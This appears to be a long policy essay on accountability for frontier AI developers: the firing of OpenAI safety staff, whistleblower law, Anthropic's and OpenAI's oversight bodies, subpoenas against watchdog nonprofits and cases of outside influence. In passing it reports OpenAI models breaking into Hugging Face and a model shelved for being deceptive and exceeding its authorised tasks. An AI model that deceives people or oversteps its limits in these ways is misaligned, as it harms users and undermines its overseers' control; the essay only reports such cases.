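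The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share. Legislators could instead pay for valuable warnings from a fixed fund, though somebody would have to judge the value of a warning about a disaster that did not happen.

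### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

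OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

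The three replied with a public letter on 8 October and separate statements:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it.
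- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

The letter also denies that they leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

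Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired the three and accused them of mishandling information, or that Korbak was METR's contact. The public does not know what information they shared, with whom, or which rules this broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI may have had a real security concern, since such details could help an attacker.

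OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be true. He may have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something that a policy prohibited him from sharing. In that case, it would matter whether the policy was clear and whether OpenAI would have fired an engineer for an equally careless disclosure to a supplier. Wang's account should be easier to check, because a request to the IT department normally leaves a record.

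Existing law would probably not protect any of them for sharing information with an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explains that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thinks that is probably right, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted fairly. The federal bill would not help either, because its list of recipients also leaves out private organisations. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, but those fired may not have been whistleblowers in the legal sense.

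They would have a better case if they had raised a qualifying concern with a manager before OpenAI fired them and could show that it contributed to the decision. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. The October letter cannot serve as that concern, because they wrote it after losing their jobs.

Such cases are hard to settle even when the employee clearly objected. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Her colleagues cannot tell who is right, and some may keep quiet about their own concerns in case she was fired for raising hers.

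The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work and signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, though it gave the assessors narrower access than an employee has.

A whistleblower law is a poor fit for Korbak's situation, because he says he was doing what OpenAI had asked of him. Developers could prevent similar disputes by writing down what staff may tell evaluators, naming someone who can quickly resolve unclear cases, and promising not to punish honest mistakes made while following those rules. The agreement with the evaluator should contain the same promise, so that the company can't quietly drop it. The company could still fire an employee who sold secrets or deliberately ignored an instruction.

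### Jacob Coxon and the New York hearing

The year's most influential insider was Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days, and that three senators with very different positions on AI then backed the same legislation.

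Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei, Altman and Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon deserves only part of the credit, because other Anthropic insiders issued warnings in the same week and the public already knew about the break-in at Hugging Face.

On 5 October Coxon testified to New York City Council. According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), he said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. He also said the companies were run like start-ups that break things and fix them later. The hearing lasted more than ten hours, and BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) lists 106 speakers. Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) names two other former insiders due to testify, Kokotajlo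 and Alex Turner, the latter formerly of Google DeepMind.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, called them whistleblowers. According to press accounts, however, Coxon mostly predicted where AI is heading and criticised the companies' culture. Such testimony is valuable because someone who has helped to train frontier models knows how confident their builders really are. But a regulator cannot investigate a forecast, whereas the attorney general could have asked for records if Coxon had said that a particular team skipped a particular test in June.

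Testimony like Coxon's may be more common because it is safer to give. A former employee who says the industry is reckless reveals no trade secrets, while one who describes a skipped test may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. If so, the public will mostly hear insiders' general fears, and the evidence for them will stay inside the companies.

### Security and trade secrets

The security and commercial reasons for redacting evaluators' reports apply to employees' disclosures too. Frontier developers are also obvious targets for foreign spies, who could pose as concerned members of a safety group.

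These reasons justify controlling who receives the information much more than they justify silence. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. But like most whistleblower laws, this immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

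A law could extend that immunity to reports of serious danger and require the employee to share no more than the recipient needs. An engineer reporting that a monitor was off for two weeks, for example, would need to hand over the dates and perhaps a log, but not the monitor's code. The receiving office would need secure systems and staff who understand the subject, and LawAI doubts that California's agencies have enough of that expertise yet.

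Bullock's objection to protecting disclosures to private groups is reasonable if any private group at all can qualify. It would be weaker for a guardian that the law had named, vetted and bound to secrecy. Protecting disclosures to that guardian would give employees who do not trust the regulator another place to report, without protecting people who send a company's files to any organisation they like.

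## Trustees and oversight bodies inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have an oversight body that an employee may be able to turn to if she trusts neither her manager nor the regulator. Members of these bodies can learn things that no outside group would hear. But each developer helped choose the first members of its own body, which makes that body an odd choice for a guardian.

### Four powers

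An oversight body inside an AI company can hold four powers, though most hold only some of them. The power to advise lets members tell the directors that a model is not ready, but the directors can ignore them. The power to see test results lets members read the results themselves instead of a summary. The power to appoint directors lets members replace the people who decide, but finding a new director can take months and a release may be days away. The power to stop a release works immediately, but members who cannot see the test results won't know when to use it.

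| Body | Advise | See | Appoint directors | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Advance notice of some major actions, and certain risk reports | Four of seven | Only if the company relies on one particular argument |
| OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Safety information, and the committee's chair can attend company board meetings | All | Yes |
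| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes, on content rules | What Meta supplies for each case | None | No, but it can overrule Meta on individual posts |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to make sure they do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested.

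Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and that one of the five seats was vacant when the company went public in November.

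Only the chair, the global health expert Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the original five trustees of Anthropic's trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) lists the other trustees in late October as Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The original trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker may be better than a machine-learning researcher at noticing when executives are explaining away a risk, but he will need someone to interpret the test results.

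#### Choosing the directors

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The company's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which lets them choose the other three.

The trust has four of the seven board seats, but it can fill only three of them on its own. When it fills the fourth, "designated" seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq would normally require an independent committee, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

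The trust has also been slow to fill the board seats it controls. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that Jay Kreps, a director the trust had appointed, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October, which left the board with three trust appointees and three other directors. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

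#### Changing or enforcing the trust

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Before the trust's terms were public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The main worry then was that investors such as Amazon and Google would overrule the trust.

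The filing makes that less likely, because Amazon and Google hold shares with no general vote. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the people the trustees are supposed to check are also best placed to override them.

Hardly anyone outside the company can enforce the trust's terms. It is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary can sue if the trustees neglect their duty. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that shareholders can sue to enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. At the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reporters expected, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint vehicle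 can also enforce the agreement, but their conduct would usually be what is in question.

#### The trust's say over releases

The trust generally cannot stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the S-1, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another company officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

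Sharma describes one exception. Both the board and the trust must approve Anthropic's Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A veto makes sense here because every developer in a race can make that argument. But Anthropic writes the report, and it can avoid the veto by arguing that the model is safe in itself. The requirement is also part of a company policy that Anthropic has already weakened once this year, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

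Anthropic has a weaker financial excuse to resist a delay than it might seem. Sharma suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they face one. Zinner reports that Anthropic had $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the year after September, or about $17 billion in 90 days if the payments are evenly spread. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sale, so it could pay its bills during a long delay, although the delay would hurt.

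### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm. In October 2025 it finished a recapitalisation that turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to block the plan. After a public campaign against an earlier version, they agreed not to, on conditions that included the following:

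- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company board's meetings and receive its safety information.
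- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

On paper, this gives the committee much more power over releases than Anthropic's trust has. The committee could have stopped GPT-5.3-Codex in February, for example, without first settling what OpenAI's framework meant. The first condition is also stricter than the duty of Anthropic's trustees, who must balance safety with shareholders' interests. Two public officials have grounds to act if OpenAI breaks its commitments, whereas no official was a party to Anthropic's arrangement.

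The main weakness is that the foundation and the company it oversees share most of their directors. When the recapitalisation closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. A director who voted for a product launch on the company's board would have to change their mind to oppose it on the foundation's board.

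The foundation also has a large financial stake, which would have been worth about $360 billion at the valuation reported in September 2026 if it had kept its whole holding. It can spend this money on good causes, so its directors could sincerely believe that a delay would harm the charity. Anthropic's trustees do not face that conflict because they hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026).

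### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, decides whether Facebook, Instagram and Threads were right to remove or keep particular posts. It has no role in releasing AI models, but it has two features that the bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI lack. It publishes its decisions with reasons, and Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Meta pays for the board through a trust, to which it initially gave $130 million, so it cannot simply stop paying salaries after a ruling it dislikes.

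The board can also recommend policy changes. Meta does not have to accept them, but it must reply publicly within 60 days, so anyone can compare what the board recommended with what Meta did. Anthropic's trustees contribute a closing commentary to the company's annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but they do not publish a record of their advice and the company's answers.

The board's best-known case shows how much it depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. It also told the board that "cross-check", a system that gave extra review to posts by prominent users, affected only a small number of decisions. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to the Wall Street Journal later showed that the system had covered 5.8 million users in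 2020. The board then publicly criticised Facebook for not being fully forthcoming, and the company conceded that its answer had been wrong.

The board could embarrass Meta after the leak because it had the right to publish, but it could not have discovered the truth without an insider. It also cannot stop Meta from rewriting the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The board later complained that the company had announced the changes hastily and without its normal procedure.

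### Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils of executives and staff to review its models. Council members have access to a great deal of information, but they work for the people they advise.

Earlier attempts at outside oversight of DeepMind did not last. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but never publicly named the members. In 2016 DeepMind's health division appointed a panel of independent reviewers, who published two critical and fairly detailed annual reports. Google announced in late 2018 that it would absorb the division, and this reorganisation was enough to end the panel without Google having to dispute its findings.

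SpaceXAI does not appear to have a comparable body. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024. Both companies' leaders signed the White House Accord, so both have promised an independent board committee on AI risks.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal control of the company. On 17 November four of its six members dismissed Altman, the chief executive and a fellow board member, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

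Investors with no vote on the matter pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many were loyal to Altman, and many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

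The directors made their position worse by refusing to explain their decision properly, even to staff. They had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

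This episode shows that a board cannot use its power to dismiss a chief executive if the employees would rather follow him than stay. The directors never told the staff that a particular model was dangerous, so the episode is weak evidence that safety oversight fails under commercial pressure, though people often cite it as proof.

Anthropic's trustees could run into the same difficulty. If their directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, they could face opposition from popular founders and from employees with valuable shares. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman reinstated. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they would also have a formal vote if the nominating committee objected to the trust's choice for the designated seat.

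### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

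According to the public account, therefore, the company's own staff ran the tests and made the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the delay, approved it or was only told about it. The committee may well have taken part, since its job is to review releases. But its work is confidential, and Kolter declined for that reason to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release.

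The decision is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes hold back a model it had planned to sell. It is much weaker evidence about the committee, because management seems to have wanted the delay too. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and OpenAI was already under investigation over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The delay was also short, as a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The committee would face a harder test if it thought a model was not safe enough but management disagreed and customers wanted it.

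### Access and dependence

The case for these bodies is that they have inside access and can act in time. Delaware law gives a director a broad right to inspect the company's books, and the company cannot redact them on the grounds that they are commercially sensitive. METR's team at Anthropic has no such right. OpenAI's committee could stop a release the same day, whereas a guardian under tripartism would normally have to go to court, where a case can take years.

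But the company still controls much of what its overseers know. A director can ask for any record she has heard of, but the answer may be wrong, as it was when Facebook's board asked about cross-check. A body that picks its own successors can also drift towards people the company finds agreeable, even if nobody intends it. And the company can often outlast its overseers, as the DeepMind reviewers and most of the OpenAI directors found. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rivals to replace a guardian who became too lenient, but at these companies the people who can replace overseers are more likely to replace one who is too strict.

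Some of these problems can be fixed. The trustees could employ a safety specialist who works inside Anthropic, owns no shares in it and answers only to them. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board, so that no founder could abolish it. However, the company would still choose the members, who might speak up no more often than those of a voluntary committee.

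A duty to publish disagreements would probably do more. If OpenAI's committee asked for a safeguard and management resisted, or if Anthropic's trust advised against a release that went ahead, the body could tell the attorney general at once and the public some months later, without the technical details. The law could also let the attorney general or a named public interest group enforce the trust's terms, instead of relying on a shareholder with tens of billions of dollars.

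## Legal and political pressure on watchdogs

A public interest group that tries to hold a developer to its promises may antagonize a company with far more money and lawyers. Developers can fire employees who speak up, but they need other ways to put pressure on outsiders.

Retaliation means punishing someone for criticising a company or helping to regulate it. It can look like three legitimate activities: seeking evidence through legal discovery, rebutting critics' arguments, and lobbying against laws they support. In discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can use a legal order called a subpoena to demand relevant evidence, even from people outside the case.

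One way to judge whether a company is retaliating against a critic is to ask whether its action would make sense if the critic had said nothing. A company would sue a researcher who stole its files whether or not she wrote about them. If it closes her account the day after she publishes an embarrassing report, the report is the more likely reason. The test only works for actions that harm critics beyond making them lose the argument. It can't apply to rebuttals, because a company can't rebut a critic who has said nothing.

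### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its plan to restructure. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a "relentless" campaign of press attacks, harassing lawsuits and "a sham bid" for its assets. The company then looked for signs that Musk was influencing the nonprofits that opposed the restructuring.

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted at least seven that had disclosed subpoenas by October 2025:

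- the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee;
- Encode, a policy group with three full-time staff that had worked on California's SB 53;
- the Future of Life Institute;
- the San Francisco Foundation;
- the campaign group Ekō;
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology;
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

Johnston and Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, also received personal subpoenas. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home at dinner time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that deputies often serve legal papers as a second job and that he understood this one had called ahead.

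Kwon published the nine requests to Calvin, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces. They fare very differently under the test:

| What OpenAI demanded | Would it make sense if Encode had never criticised OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Records of Musk founding or funding Encode | Yes. OpenAI could have asked a silent go-between, such as a bank, the same thing |
| Documents about Musk's bid for OpenAI | Yes, though Encode was unlikely to have any |
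| Messages about OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Partly. Musk had sought Zuckerberg's help with the bid and once gave the institute $10 million, but campaign groups also talk to each other for ordinary reasons |
| Every funder, with amounts and dates | No. A question about Musk and OpenAI's competitors would have been enough |
| Everything about OpenAI's governance | No. OpenAI has its own records, so it would mainly learn what its critics were saying |
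| Everything about SB 53 | No. The lawsuit was not about the bill |

OpenAI also asked about Musk's part in an open letter criticising the company. This request fails the test if the test is applied mechanically, because there would have been no letter without criticism. But the counterclaims gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask whether Musk was behind the letter.

The demand about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. Calvin said it covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and it arrived while the legislature was still debating the bill. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly received similar demands about two other bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

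#### OpenAI's defence

Kwon said that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court, supporting some of Musk's arguments, and that it had not fully disclosed its funding. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon said the demand for "all" documents about SB 53 was standard language that lawyers on each side then narrow by negotiation.

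Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, agreed that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to ask narrow, well-founded questions about Musk. But he pointed out that Encode's brief already included funding information, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed briefs.

The evidence of links to Musk was also weak. OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The company's elderly owners said they had named it after the street's old name. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports that OpenAI also accused the coalition of breaking state lobbying laws in a complaint to a California regulator.

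Kwon found it suspicious that the Midas Project was so new. According to Futurism, Johnston replied that he had formed it 19 months earlier and had never taken money from Musk. By that account, it was founded within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit in early 2024. The timing might justify asking the group about Musk, but it hardly justifies demanding the name of every donor.

Kwon's point about negotiation describes how large companies' lawyers deal with one another, but a group with one employee may not know that the first demand is only an opening bid. Outside lawyers may have written the demands with little supervision, but Kwon defended them after reading them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized them, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his career.

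Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes a letter in which OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a federal safety agreement or the EU's Code of Practice. The letter was lawful lobbying, and OpenAI did not need to see Encode's messages to send it.

#### What the courts decided

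No court appears to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon later said that discovery had closed.

The nearest ruling concerned Musk's bid. OpenAI had asked the court to make Meta produce documents about the bid, and Meta objected that OpenAI should get them from Musk (Malay Mail, 2025). The judge had first allowed discovery on the bid, but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". On 29 August the court postponed all discovery on the subject (Koenig, 2025). The judge evidently thought OpenAI was asking for too much, but did not find that it was retaliating against anyone.

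Musk lost his suit against OpenAI in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). Emails about SB 53 could not have helped the jury decide whether he had sued in time.

### What a subpoena costs a small group

Calvin estimated that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston, pointing to The Midas Project's tax filing, said the group had an income of less than $75,000 in the year before its subpoena.

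Suppose a lawyer charges $500 an hour. Reading the subpoena, advising the group and writing objections might take 20 hours, or $10,000. If the company asks a judge to enforce the subpoena, another 60 hours would bring the bill to $40,000, more than half of the Midas Project's income for a year. Complying isn't cheap either. At 50 messages an hour, checking 10,000 messages would take a sole employee five weeks. (The hours and rates are assumptions, and a complicated dispute could cost far more.)

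Losing access to insurance and sources may harm a watchdog for longer than legal fees do. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. His group's report on OpenAI had drawn on confidential conversations with former employees. Full compliance would have given the company material from those conversations, and sources might have stopped talking to him if they had thought he would comply.

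### A lawsuit against a research group

X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023. The centre had published reports that hate speech was flourishing on the platform. X alleged that the centre had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and had obtained other data through someone else's login.

A company might well bring such a claim against someone who collected data and published nothing, but it would ask for the cost of the intrusion. X instead sought at least tens of millions of dollars for the loss of advertisers who left after reading the reports. It did not sue for defamation, which would have meant challenging whether the reports were true. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed.

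xAI bought X in 2025, so the platform now belongs to a frontier developer. The centre has continued to criticise both. In January 2026 it estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. By then its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, was fighting the US government too. The State Department had moved in December 2025 to bar him from the country, accusing him and four other Europeans of promoting censorship, and a judge temporarily stopped officials from detaining him.

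### Account bans

A company can close a watchdog's account without going to court. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, and banned him again when he opened a new account. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who tried to violate copyright.

Midjourney could defend suspending Southen's account by saying that he deliberately produced infringing images, but most tests for that fault involve doing so. A customer who made the same images and told nobody would probably have kept their account. Disney and Universal took the problem Southen found seriously enough to sue Midjourney over similar images in 2025. A safe harbour that covered account suspensions might have protected him.

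### Money in elections

Political committees mostly target the legislators who could give watchdogs more power. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 and had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money.

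The committee's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By February 2026 it had spent more than $1 million on advertisements against him. They attacked his past work for the software company Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration authorities, although Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, had co-founded Palantir.

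This spending fails the test, since the committee would not have opposed Bores if he had never sponsored an AI law. That does not make it illegitimate, because voters are entitled to hear from a law's opponents, and a legislator has to answer for his record in a way that a nonprofit does not. The choice of subject is more troubling, because an advertisement about immigration does not inform voters about the RAISE Act, yet other legislators can still learn from it that sponsoring such a law might hurt them politically.

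Safety-minded developers and donors spend money too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and does not have to name its donors. An affiliated committee spent $450,000 on helping Bores. This spending makes sponsoring an AI law less daunting, but a legislator may then owe a seat to one of the companies the law regulates, and might hesitate to support a rule that Anthropic disliked.

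### Defences and their limits

Most American states have laws to counter strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), which aim to silence critics by exhausting them. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that a claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim will probably succeed. If the plaintiff can't, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. Breyer applied this law against X.

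The United States has no federal law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, known as SLAPPs, and California's anti-SLAPP law does not cover claims under federal statutes. California's law also applies only to claims against a critic, so it was little use to the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed but did not sue. The EU's anti-SLAPP directive, which member states had to adopt by May 2026, covers only civil cases with a cross-border element.

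Federal court rules give better protection against subpoenas. Someone outside the case can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and the company that sent the subpoena must then ask a judge to order compliance. The judge must protect the outsider from significant expense and can penalise lawyers who impose an undue burden. So when Encode refused, OpenAI had to decide whether to defend the SB 53 demand in court. But a group without a lawyer could easily miss the deadline.

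The Constitution also limits demands for the names of a group's supporters. The Supreme Court established this in 1958, when Alabama sought the NAACP's membership lists. Courts still enforce this limit, as Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) shows. That subpoena came from a state official, however, and the constitutional question is less direct when a company demands names in a private lawsuit.

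A legal defence fund can pay for a lawyer in those first 14 days. Its donors would have to expect questions about their motives, since OpenAI wanted to know who was paying its critics. Insurance works only if a group buys it before a dispute starts, and an insurer can raise the premium after one dispute. Groups could instead pool their risks, as investigative newsrooms do through Reporters Shield, a membership scheme launched in 2023.

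Contract terms against retaliation, such as those the AI Evaluator Forum wants, protect evaluators whom a developer has invited in. They could not have protected the Midas Project, which had no contract with OpenAI.

James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor whom Field interviewed, suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Courts or legislators could require a large company to pay these fees when it subpoenas a small nonprofit that is not a party to the case. The company would then have a reason to narrow its demands before sending them.

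### Did the pressure work?

The groups that went public mostly continued their work. A few months after SB 53 became law, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, and the Future of Life Institute still grades the company. Encode gained sympathy from the publicity, including from inside OpenAI. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission on its nonprofit, called the subpoenas "distressing" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

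Grants could also quiet critics, though more gently. But PICO California, a community organising network, accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation and said it would stay in the coalition pressing the foundation for more independence.

These examples may understate the deterrent effect of subpoenas, because people learn about a subpoena mainly when the recipient is willing to talk. Johnston thought the tactic might have worked if he had been a little less experienced. Even Calvin said little in public until the governor had signed SB 53, though that was because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill.

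If ten other groups dropped plans to criticise a developer after reading about Johnston's insurance, or a former employee decided not to call him, there would be no court filing or news story to count. Researchers could at least run a confidential survey of small nonprofits, their lawyers and their insurers, asking which projects the nonprofits had abandoned and why.

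## Cases in which outsiders changed a developer's conduct

Developers often change course after criticism, and their critics naturally take the credit. But the company may have been about to change anyway. A case counts here as influence if it passes four tests:

1. Outsiders asked for something specific.
2. The developer later did it, or something close to it.
3. Some evidence connects the two, such as the company's own explanation or a revised document that answers the objection.
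4. No other explanation fits the facts better.

The evidence is strong if a case passes all four tests, moderate if another cause may have mattered as much, and weak if it consists of little besides timing. The tests miss cases in which a company behaves well because it expects criticism, since nobody then needs to demand anything.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, which made it easier for him to speak.

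Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the clause should not have existed, and that staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Piper then published company documents, some signed by senior executives, that set out OpenAI's power over the shares. Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

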